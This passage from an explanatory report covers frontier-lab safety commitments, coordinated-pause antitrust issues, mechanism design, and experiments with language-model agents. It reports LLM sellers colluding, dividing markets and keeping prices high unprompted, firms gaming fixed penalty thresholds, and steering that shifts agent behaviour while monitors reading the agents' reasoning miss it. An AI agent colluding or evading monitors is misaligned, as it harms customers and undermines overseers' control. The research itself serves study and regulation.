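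Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement: tests could not show clearly whether models had passed the dangerous thresholds, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. To illustrate the last point, it cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

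*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Mowshowitz, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. This loss of trust is a drawback of the change. Unlike Schelling's buyer, who would have lost his bet by giving in, Anthropic owed nobody a payment. Anthropic responds that it always meant the policy to be a living document.

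The criticism returned in November, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers cited the February change. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The two versions of Anthropic's policy show that it did weaken the pledge. "Quietly" is harder to defend for the February change, because the company announced and explained it on the day it took effect.

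Less than two weeks later, Anthropic restrained itself though no rule required it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable successors. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) adds that over 100 employees were moving from training to safety and security work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

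### The lawsuit over joint restraint

If rivals carry on when one company stops, the obvious remedy is for everyone to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed.

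Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would reduce what customers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. As of 3 October, the court had not certified the case as a class action (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

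The complaint treats the slowdown as the two firms' joint cap, and subscribers as the customers who bear the loss. The companies justify the slowdown as a way to prevent harm to everyone else, like the damage downriver. The suit therefore depends partly on whether a court may weigh that harm against the customers' loss, and partly on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Huamani quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that companies don't need to wait for one.

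*Coordinated Pausing* compares four ways to organize a joint pause after a model shows dangerous capabilities:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

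The middle two are exposed to antitrust law because they involve an agreement between competitors. A legal duty avoids that problem and also binds developers who would never have agreed, at least within the country that passes the law.

### Should one developer hold back?

Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster. These invented numbers illustrate the disagreement.

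| What the developers do | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All three carry on | 5.9% |
| One stops and the others don't react | 4.0% |
| One stops, and the others hurry until each has a 3% risk | 5.9% |
| All carry on but copy a safer practice that halves each one's risk | 3.0% |

The simplest argument for stopping is that a developer at least removes the risk from its own models. Companies can do this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training after a security breach. The argument against stopping is leakage, which cancels the whole benefit in the third row. No source here measures how much rivals speed up when one developer slows down. The amount probably depends on whether computing power, researchers and customers move to those rivals.

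In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) relies on the effect in the last row when he argues that a company that stays in the race can get others to copy its safety practices. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. This is some evidence that safety practices can be strategic complements, though a company gives up far less by publishing a policy than by stopping work.

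Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when a company leads the race in order to set an example, it also pushes its rivals to race. He notes that Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from behind, though a less powerful one. A company could therefore give up some of its lead and still keep some influence.

Stopping looks worse if the outcome depends on who builds the most powerful system first. Roger Dearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic gets there quickly and 60 percent if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. But every developer can assume that the odds are best if it gets there first, and they can't all be right. The calculation also leaves out any chance that stopping would persuade the others to slow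 down.

That chance is central to Lifland's argument in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Amodei favours slowing down but calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so a purely American restriction would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the offer is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

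## Use charges and penalties where actions cannot be blocked

Most of the restrictions so far depend on someone who can stop an action before it takes effect, and often nobody can. A city does not have barriers on every road, and a regulator may learn of a secret deal between two firms months later, if at all. The designer can still change what an action is worth to the agent by charging for it, punishing it afterwards or paying for an alternative.

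Changing payoffs can also be better than blocking an action when the agent knows more than the designer about the action's value. In the crossing example, a charge let the ambulance through, while a ban would have held it back.

### A toll on the narrow road

On Pigou's narrow road, the journey takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. Each extra driver spends *x* hours on the road and also delays the drivers already there by a total of *x* hours. Selfish drivers ignore the delay they cause, so a marginal-cost toll charges them for it. The average journey is shortest when half the drivers use the narrow road, so the toll should be the monetary value of half an hour.

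The narrow road then costs a driver *x* + 0.5, while the wide road still costs 1, so drivers switch roads until half are on each. The average journey falls from 1 hour to 0.75 hours. Without the charge, the city could achieve this only by telling half the drivers which road to take.

The toll doesn't have to be exact. A toll of either 0.2 or 0.8 cuts the average journey to 0.84 hours and achieves nearly two thirds of the possible saving.

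Drivers gain nothing until the city returns the toll revenue. Each spends either an hour on the wide road or half an hour plus the toll on the narrow one, so everyone still bears a cost of 1. The whole saving is in the revenue, which averages 0.25 per driver. If the city divides it equally among all drivers, whichever road they use, each driver's cost falls to 0.75. If the city refunded only the drivers who had paid, the toll would have no effect.

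A toll also sorts drivers by how much they value their time. Suppose half of them value an hour at $30 and the other half at $10, and the toll is $10. Saving half an hour is worth $15 to the first group and $5 to the second, so only the first group takes the narrow road. Drivers lose time worth $12.50 on average. Alternating odd and even number plates would also put half the drivers on each road, but regardless of how much they value their time, and the average loss would be $15.

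### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

To set the toll, the city has to know how traffic affects travel time and roughly what time is worth to the drivers. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, named after three economists, get the values from the agents instead. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the designer chooses the outcome with the highest total. Agent *i* then pays

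(the most the others could have had without *i*) − (what the others get).

As with the toll, each agent pays for the loss it causes the others. Suppose only one vehicle can use the crossing, which is worth 20 to an ambulance and 2 to the other vehicle. The ambulance goes and pays 2, which is what the other vehicle loses by not crossing.

Agents have no reason to lie about their values, because an agent's value minus its payment equals the total value of the chosen outcome minus an amount that its own report can't change. Each agent therefore does best when the designer chooses the outcome with the highest true total value. If the second driver claimed that crossing was worth 25, they would win but pay 20 for something worth 2 to them.

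The reports can be very long, however. Monderer and Tennenholtz note in *K-Implementation* (2004; posted online in 2011) that in an auction of *m* goods, a full report takes 2*ᵐ* numbers, one for each combination. For 20 goods, that is over a million. The designer must also find the best outcome and be able to carry it out. A toll lets drivers choose their own road, so it requires only a way to record which road each driver used.

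### Promises that cost nothing

Monderer and Tennenholtz study a designer with much less power, who can't charge anyone, forbid anything or change the rules. The designer can only promise payments, and the agents trust those promises.

Suppose this designer wants the first vehicle at the crossing to go and the second to wait. The designer promises the first vehicle 11 if both go, and the second vehicle 3 if both wait. The payoffs become:

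| | Second waits | Second goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First waits** | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First goes** | 2, 0 | 1, −10 |

Going is now the dominant action for the first vehicle, since it yields 2 rather than 0 or 1 rather than 0, depending on what the second does. Waiting is dominant for the second vehicle, since it yields 3 rather than 2 or 0 rather than −10, depending on what the first does. Neither therefore needs to predict the other's choice. The first goes, the second waits, and the designer pays nothing because neither condition was met.

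Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest cost of bringing about a joint action is the sum, over all agents, of the most each could gain by deviating alone. This sum is zero exactly when the joint action is a Nash equilibrium. At (wait, wait), each vehicle could gain 2 by going, so keeping the crossing empty would cost 4 per meeting.

The designer must be able to observe what the agents did, and the agents must believe the promises. If only the first driver believes them, the result can be worse than with no promises. The first driver goes because the promised 11 covers the cost of a crash. If the second driver expects the first to wait, the second driver also goes, the two collide, and the designer owes 11.

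Private information causes another difficulty because a designer that can't tell agents apart has to promise them all the same payments, even though it may want them to act differently. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that in some such games no payment is large enough to get the actions the designer wants, though promises still work at no cost in certain VCG auctions.

### How large a penalty must be

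The two firms that chose quantities could secretly agree to make 27 units each instead of 36. Each would then earn 1,458 a month instead of 1,296, a gain of 162. If the law forbids this, the penalty deters a firm that cares only about money when

probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain.

With a detection probability of 0.2, the penalty must be at least 162/0.2 = 810. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker, who formalized it in 1968.

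To detect a violation, a regulator must carry out an inspection, and the inspection must uncover the violation. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models these steps separately. If the regulator inspects 40 percent of the time and an inspection uncovers half of all violations, the probability of detecting a violation is 20 percent.

The penalty may need to be much larger when gains build up between inspections. If the regulator has a 0.2 chance of finding the deal each month, the deal lasts five months on average and the firm gains 810, so a single penalty of 810 is still enough. But if the regulator looks only once a year, with the same 0.2 chance, the firm has gained 1,944 by then and the penalty must be 9,720. A penalty of 810 for each month of violation would have the same effect, if the regulator could prove how long the deal had lasted.

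Later violations may also be worth more than earlier ones. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) gives the example of a thief who steals nuclear material in stages and gains most from the theft that completes a bomb. A penalty that deters the first theft may therefore be far too small to deter the last. The thief also keeps the gains from earlier undetected thefts, even if caught later.

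### When the inspector also chooses

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but inspectors also respond to incentives. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 30, detects any violation, and earns a reward of 100 if there is one. If the firm violates with probability *x*, inspecting is worth 100*x* − 30, so the inspector is indifferent when *x* is 30 percent. If the inspector inspects with probability *y*, violating is worth 162 − 810*y* to the firm, so the firm is indifferent when *y* is 20 percent.

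These two rates form the only equilibrium. If the firm always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, and the firm would then start to violate.

| Arrangement | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 810 | 20% | 30% |
| Penalty of 1,620 | 10% | 30% |
| Penalty of 810, and inspections cost 15 | 20% | 15% |
| Penalty of 810, and the inspector commits to a rate just above 20% | Just above 20% | 0% |

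In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) modeled police and speeding drivers and found that doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. He argued that people who expect a larger fine to reduce speeding treat the police like the weather, which doesn't respond to what people do, when in fact police may patrol less if drivers slow down. Rewarding drivers for obeying the law has the same weakness, so he recommended changing the police's payoffs instead.

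A larger fine reduces violations if the inspector keeps it, as in *Inspection and crime prevention*, because it also makes inspecting more rewarding.

Rauhut and Junker tested the theory on 196 people. Some earned money in a quiz and could then steal from each other, while others could pay to inspect them. A thief gained 5 points, and the penalty for being caught was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. The theory predicted that people would steal half the time under both penalties, and that the inspection rate would fall from 83 to 20 percent under the larger one. In the experiment, the larger penalty reduced both theft and inspection, but it reduced theft more.

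Rauhut and Junker attribute the difference to people's limited ability to reason about each other's strategies. If they are right, a large penalty may work less well against software that reasons better.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) simulated citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, until chance leaves either everyone or no one committing crimes. The crime-free outcome was more likely when penalties were either large or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely when they were intermediate. Because people in the model only copy others, crime cannot return once it has disappeared, so the result is a weak guide to places where newcomers keep arriving.

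### Committing to an inspection rate

The last row of the table shows the benefit of commitment. Von Stengel proves that an inspector who publicly commits to the equilibrium inspection rate gets full compliance. The firm is indifferent at exactly that rate, but a tiny increase would make complying strictly better. Tsebelis concluded that the equilibrium would stay the same even if police chose their inspection rate first. He argued that if they inspected more than the equilibrium rate, drivers would stop speeding and the police would want to cut back, but this argument fails if the police can't cut back.

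The inspector needs a way to prove the commitment, such as a public lottery that decides when to inspect. Suppose the budget covers one inspection in three months, and a firm caught violating loses as much as it would have gained and has no further chance to violate. By von Stengel's formula, the lottery should select the first month with probability 1/4 and, if it doesn't, the second month with probability 1/3. If neither month is selected, the inspection takes place in the third.

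The firm complies until the inspection and violates every month afterward. It commits 0.75 violations on average, compared with three without inspections. The firm in this model sees each inspection and knows when none remain, so a regulator might do better by hiding how many are left.

In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected that models should treat the police and the public as meeting repeatedly. Repeated encounters let an agency take an agent's record into account. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe models in which a firm's past compliance affects how often the agency inspects it and what penalty it expects. A firm with a good record then has more to lose than the fine, which may explain why many firms comply even when expected penalties are low.

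### Rewards for reaching a goal over time

A designer's goal may concern a whole sequence of events, such as two robots never being in the same place. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2024) studies how to spend a limited budget on rewards so that self-interested agents meet such a goal. The designer writes the goal in linear temporal logic. Like the notation for strategies, this logic uses "always", "eventually" and "until", but it does not specify who can enforce the result. The rewards depend on the agent and its situation.

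In their example, two robots travel back and forth between opposite corners of a grid three squares wide and two high. A robot loses 1 point for each move and gains 3 for reaching its target corner. Each robot can take a shortest route through either middle square. Taking the same middle square is an equilibrium, as is taking different ones, because the robots themselves lose nothing by meeting.

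Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish weak implementation, where at least one equilibrium must meet the goal, from strong implementation, where an equilibrium must exist and every equilibrium must meet the goal. Weak implementation already holds here without any rewards. To achieve strong implementation, the designer could give the first robot a reward of 1 for each visit to one middle square and the second robot a reward of 1 for each visit to the other. Unlike the promises at the crossing, these rewards must be given on every trip.

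Weak and strong implementation are both PSPACE-complete for general goals, so no known method solves every case quickly. For simpler goals of the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening", weak implementation is NP-complete. Strong implementation is harder because the designer has to rule out every bad equilibrium as well as find a good one.

### Leaving no agent worse off

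Firms may leave a market if a charge makes them worse off. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, design taxes and subsidies that avoid this. The regulator only moves money between agents, so the payments always add up to zero. At the new equilibrium, agent *i* receives

(its old payoff − its new payoff before transfers) + *sᵢ* × (the rise in the agents' total payoff).

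The first part compensates the agent for any loss, or taxes away its gain. The second gives it a share *sᵢ* of the improvement, and the shares add up to 1. The new total must be at least as high as the old one, since otherwise there isn't enough money to compensate everyone.

Suppose the regulator wants firm 1, which pollutes the river, to cut its output from 36 to 18 while firm 2 stays at 36. Firm 1 pays firm 2 a charge of 36 for each unit firm 1 makes above 18, and firm 2 pays firm 1 a charge of 18 for each unit firm 2 makes above 36. These charges make 18 and 36 the firms' best responses to each other. At these outputs, firm 1 earns 972 and firm 2 earns 1,944. A fixed transfer of 486 from firm 2 to firm 1 leaves each with 1,458, which is 162 more than each earned when both made 36.

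There is no leakage, whereas a simple cap of 18 on firm 1 would have led firm 2 to make 45. But customers again pay 66 instead of 48, because only the firms count as agents. Yan and colleagues find a similar result in a simulated market where four firms choose prices. Every price rises, one from 3.26 to 4.23, and no firm loses. They present this as a possible tool for controlling prices, but their welfare measure in that example leaves out the buyers.

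With only two agents, one must receive whatever the other pays, so the regulator can't reach some targets that would benefit both. With three or more, the regulator can reach the best target that doesn't lower the agents' total payoff, provided the payoffs meet certain mathematical conditions.

Yan and colleagues also describe an "agent priority paradox". If the regulator gives one agent's payoff much more weight than the others', the best target may not raise the total payoff. That leaves no improvement to share, so every agent, including the favoured one, ends up with the payoff it started with.

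The guarantee applies once the agents' choices have settled, so an agent may still lose money before then. The regulator also has to know the agents' payoffs, and a firm that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses. Yan and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that these goals can't all be met in certain games where agents have private information.

### How charges and penalties fail

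Penalties stop working when an agent can't pay them. If the chance of detecting the firms' secret deal fell to 0.1, the monthly penalty would have to be 1,620, more than the 1,458 a firm earns in a month. A designer who promises payments can also run out of money. At the crossing, the designer pays nothing if the promise of 11 works, but drivers will believe the promise only if the designer could pay it.

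Penalizing innocent firms by mistake weakens deterrence because it makes complying less attractive. If the regulator wrongly penalizes innocent firms 5 percent of the time, violating raises a firm's chance of being penalized by 15 percentage points instead of 20. The penalty then has to rise from 810 to 1,080, and an innocent firm pays 54 a month on average. If guilty and innocent firms were equally likely to be penalized, no penalty would deter anyone.

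Larger penalties can also make people reluctant to impose them. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less likely to punish a suspect when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain. The participants cared much more about sparing the innocent than about catching the guilty. A 2015 paper with the same title adds a model in which this reluctance reduces the deterrent effect of high fines.

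Agents can collude against the designer. With the promised payments at the crossing, the vehicles get 2 between them if they behave as intended, but 3 if both wait and the second collects its payment, so they could agree to wait and split the money. Lowering that payment from 3 to 2 removes the profit from colluding, and the second vehicle still never does worse by waiting than by going. In the VCG example, the ambulance would pay nothing if the other driver agreed to report a value of zero.

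An inspector can collude as well. A firm facing a penalty of 810 would pay almost that much to keep a violation unreported, while the inspector earns only 100 for reporting it. Both gain from any bribe between those amounts, and a larger penalty widens that range.

Finally, agents may treat a fine as a price. In an early draft, Strassmair (2007) reports an experiment in which people on average stole more as penalties and detection rates rose, except when these were very high. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) compared fines with a tedious task that people disliked about as much as paying the fine. The task deterred theft best when combined with a strict procedure for convicting people. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that fines convey moral disapproval less effectively.

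Software may respond to disapproval even less. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found that sanctions reduced collusion in a simulated market run by language models, while a written ban had no reliable effect.

The designer of a toll wants drivers to treat it as a price, because the toll equals the harm and some drivers should pay it. Treating a charge as a price is a problem when the designer wants the action to stop altogether. If the gain from the firms' secret deal rises from 162 to 200, a penalty of 810 still costs them only 162 on average, so they will go ahead with the deal. A penalty meant as a ban therefore needs an average cost well above the largest gain the designer expects.

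## Apply restrictions to language-model agents

Penalties can influence any agent that responds to payoffs, but people can also restrict a language-model agent in ordinary words. The agent's owner connects the model to tools, such as an email account or a payment system, and gives it a prompt, which is text that describes its task and situation. The model chooses an action, receives the result as text, and chooses again.

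### Where a restriction can sit

| Place | Example | Information it needs to take account of other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction not to collude | Reports of the others' actions, added to the prompt |
| Training | Adjusting the model until it prices competitively | The same reports, since a trained model still sees only its prompt |
| Permission layer around the tools | A program that refuses orders above 50 units | The others' orders, if their owners share them |
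| Platform rules | A marketplace's limit on each seller's share | Every order on the platform |
| Sanctions | A fine for dividing a market | A record of everyone's past actions |

A ban in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Training the model to avoid an action has a longer-lasting effect but is no more certain to work. A permission layer, like a shield, checks each request before a tool carries it out, so it can stop a payment even if someone has tricked the model into requesting it. However, the layer usually belongs to one owner and receives only requests from that owner's agents.

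A platform can compare all agents' orders before executing any, so it is the natural place to limit their joint action. Sanctions require only a record of what the agents did, but they are applied after the harm has occurred.

Suppose a regulator wants no firm to supply more than 80 percent of a product. If firm 1 supplies 50 units, it complies only if firm 2 supplies at least 12.5. A permission layer on firm 1 can't check this without knowing how much firm 2 supplies. If firm 2 then leaves the market, firm 1 breaks the rule without changing its own supply.

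### Rules that agents break together

Several agents can each follow a rule and still break it together. Suppose a company forbids its agents from revealing any individual's pay. In May, the payroll agent tells a caller that a team of five costs 30,000 a month. In June, the budget agent tells the same caller that the team now costs 24,500. The caller knows that only Dana left in between, and so can work out that she earned 5,500 a month.

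A permission layer on each agent would pass both answers, because neither contains an individual's pay. A shared layer could allow either figure and refuse the other, much as a central shield can let either vehicle cross but not both. It would need a record of earlier answers and of Dana's departure, and would have to work out what the two figures reveal together. That is much harder than scanning a message for a salary. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that privacy law can also limit shared logs when the agents belong to different organisations.

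### Two firms that divided two markets

Firms can likewise divide a market even when neither firm's actions look wrong on their own. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language-model firms sell the same two products, A and B, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. In each of 50 rounds, the firms chose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product was 100 minus half its total output. Firm 1's unit costs were 40 for A and 50 for B, and firm 2's were the reverse.

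Each firm was prompted to maximize its long-run profit, and nobody suggested that the firms cooperate. They could see up to 30 past rounds and write notes for their own later use, but they could not message each other.

In all ten runs with these costs, each firm specialized more in its cheaper product than it would at the competitive equilibrium. In eight runs, they settled at about 80 units of the cheaper product and 5 of the other. When both products cost the same to make, the firms split production roughly evenly.

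Dividing a market usually raises prices, but the firms produced so much that it probably didn't here. With 85 units of each product on sale, the price is 57.5, compared with 63.3 in equilibrium. Lin and colleagues point out that the firms could often have earned more by producing less. Firms with a market to themselves may later learn to hold back supply, which would raise prices.

### No rules, a written ban and a ladder of penalties

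Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements in the same kind of market. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond the market's own. In the second, a notice in the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market or holding back supply. It warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms but attached no penalty.

The third arrangement added a public ladder of penalties. After each round, a program looked for four signs of collusion in the firms' output:

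- both firms changing output in the same direction at once
- the firms' outputs staying very similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating a product
- a firm concentrating on one product.

The program first issued a warning. If the signs persisted, it fined the firm 35 percent of the round's profit, then 75 percent, then all of it, and as a last resort suspended the firm. A firm could regain good standing, and every round it received a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover. The program could impose only the penalties in the published rules, and it logged every penalty it imposed.

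The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three lightweight models from different companies. Three of the six pairings matched a model with itself, and three mixed two models. Each pairing ran 15 times under each arrangement, for a total of 90 runs per arrangement. The researchers scored each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion).

| Arrangement | Mean tier | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
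|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The ladder lowered the mean tier for all six pairings. The written ban lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

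### What the ladder measured

The researchers chose the penalties in trial runs and fixed them before collecting these results, so they did not tune the rules to the final data. But the program that detected collusion and the tiers that scored it both depended on how far one firm dominated each product and how far each firm specialized. The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities". A firm could therefore improve its score by moving output from one product to the other, whatever happened to prices.

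The table applies the study's tiers to four possible outcomes, using Lin and colleagues' costs and demand.

| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Each firm's profit per round | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competitive equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 80 and 5 (Lin and colleagues' typical run) | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 60 and 0 (full collusion) | 70 | 1,800 | 4 |
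| 35 and 25 | 70 | 1,550 | 0 |

The second row counts as severe collusion even though customers pay less than in equilibrium. In the last row, customers pay the full monopoly price and the firms score zero. The program might still catch those firms because their outputs stay similar, but two competitors with equal costs would produce equal amounts even without colluding.

The ladder clearly stopped firms from dividing the market, but whether it lowered prices is much less certain. Total profits were 16 percent lower under the ladder than with no rules, but the fines themselves reduced profits, so the drop doesn't show that customers paid less.

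Penalties also stayed frequent. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only 9 runs had no warning or penalty. With Lin and colleagues' numbers, full collusion adds 356 to a firm's profit per round, while even the lowest fine would take away 630. Firms that calculated well would have stopped colluding after a fine or two, but the runs averaged nearly five fines each. Either the models learned slowly or the program fined some firms that were not colluding.

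Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. One test for regaining good standing requires the sum of the firms' squared market shares to be at most 0.65, so a firm with 77 percent of a product's market passes.

The study had only two firms, which could not talk to each other, and no new firm could enter. It also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice in the notices. That advice was more specific than the written ban and changed from round to round.

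### Penalties in pricing games

Other researchers have tested penalties on models that set prices, where it is easier to tell whether customers benefit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) starts from a finding by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer that GPT-4 sellers kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Garra used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in a market with two sellers. Each unit cost 1 to make, the equilibrium price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. The collusion index is 0 at the equilibrium price and 1 at the monopoly price.

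| Intervention | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Prompt warns that the market is monitored | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Hidden damages payments | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The damages equalled a seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a probability of detection that rose with the market price. The regulator deducted this amount every period without explaining it. The sellers saw only that high prices earned less than expected. Their notes contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator, so a penalty can apparently work on a language model that doesn't know about it.

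Real damages would be harder to learn from, because courts award them rarely and years later. The regulator in this experiment also knew the equilibrium price, which a real regulator would have to estimate. Garra ran each condition only seven times and calls the results exploratory.

The wording of the sellers' own prompt mattered more than the damages did. The results in the table come from a prompt that warned sellers not to undermine profitability. A second prompt encouraged them to experiment and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. With no regulator, sellers with the second prompt charged only 1.40. But the sellers' owners choose the prompt, and they earn more with the first one.

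Fines did much less in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). The sellers used a small DeepSeek reasoning model, and another copy of the model acted as a "warden", which set the fines and was told to keep prices low while fining the sellers as little as possible. With two sellers, the fines reduced an index of excess profit from 0.44 to 0.39. With three sellers, the index rose from 0.15 to 0.31, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rise may be due to chance.

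The warden took about 3 to 4 percent of profits, and Garra's damages averaged less than 5 percent in the final periods, so small fines do not fully explain the result. Garra's damages followed a formula, so a seller that overcharged more always lost more, whereas the warden had to judge each case itself and may have judged badly. Garra also used a more capable model for the sellers, which may have detected the pattern sooner.

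### When a written ban works

The same paper tested written bans on collusion with two models. Sellers run by the small DeepSeek model charged an average of 1.67 with no ban. When their prompt also told them to avoid collusion, they charged 1.90 and earned less, so both sellers and customers were worse off. The ban seems to have confused the model. Sellers run by GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, lowered their price from 1.55 to 1.47 under the same ban, exactly the competitive price.

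Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found an even stronger effect with GPT-5 Mini. Two patient sellers charged 57 percent more than the competitive price. After the researchers told them to avoid collusion, they charged 29 percent less than the competitive price, barely above cost. That result comes from five runs.

This same model divided markets more when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues banned it from doing so. The games may explain the difference, since a seller can avoid collusion by cutting its price, whereas a firm with two products and unequal costs has to work out how much it can specialize without colluding. A ban's success in one market is weak evidence that it will work in another.

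Someone also has to make sure the ban stays in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms may have no incentive to include a ban and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

### Changing the model from inside

Designers can also adjust the model itself. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* describes an experiment with steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it reasons. The researchers replayed past games to find the moments that most raised or lowered the sellers' later profits. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of moment.

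Adding this pattern raised the average price to 1.77, and subtracting it lowered the price to 1.49, close to the competitive level. The model's written reasoning gave no sign of the change. Another language model read the reasoning and estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 percent in every condition, and six other models also failed to detect the change. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could therefore miss a large change in the agent's behaviour.

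The effect of steering also depended on the share of sellers the researchers steered. The strength of the steering strongly predicted profits when they steered one seller out of two, but the relationship was no longer statistically reliable when they steered one out of three.

### Changing the market instead

A platform can limit the information sellers receive instead of the prices they charge. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two DeepSeek sellers charged 22 percent more than the competitive price when both received each other's past prices. When only one received the other's past prices, the excess fell to 7 percent. The seller without that information could not detect whether its rival was cooperating, so it held its price steady and the other undercut it. With GPT-5 Mini, the same change reduced the excess only from 57 to 42 percent.

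Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. Three DeepSeek sellers charged 36 percent above the competitive price, four charged 11 percent above it, and five charged 3 percent above it. A regulator who allowed a third seller into a market of two might therefore see prices rise at first.

Garra's random seller had a larger effect than any other intervention in that study. It drew its prices from around the old equilibrium rather than setting them to undercut other sellers. Using this intervention in practice would require someone to run a real business that set prices this way, and Garra notes that prices below the new equilibrium of 1.38 are not necessarily a good target.

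Researchers have found similar problems in auctions and marketplaces. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Agrawal and others (2025) on collusion between language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit bids. They also cite Affonso (2026), who describes how a platform and its sellers can each learn to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents without any agreement. A platform that benefits from high prices may be a poor choice of regulator.

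### Agents that police each other

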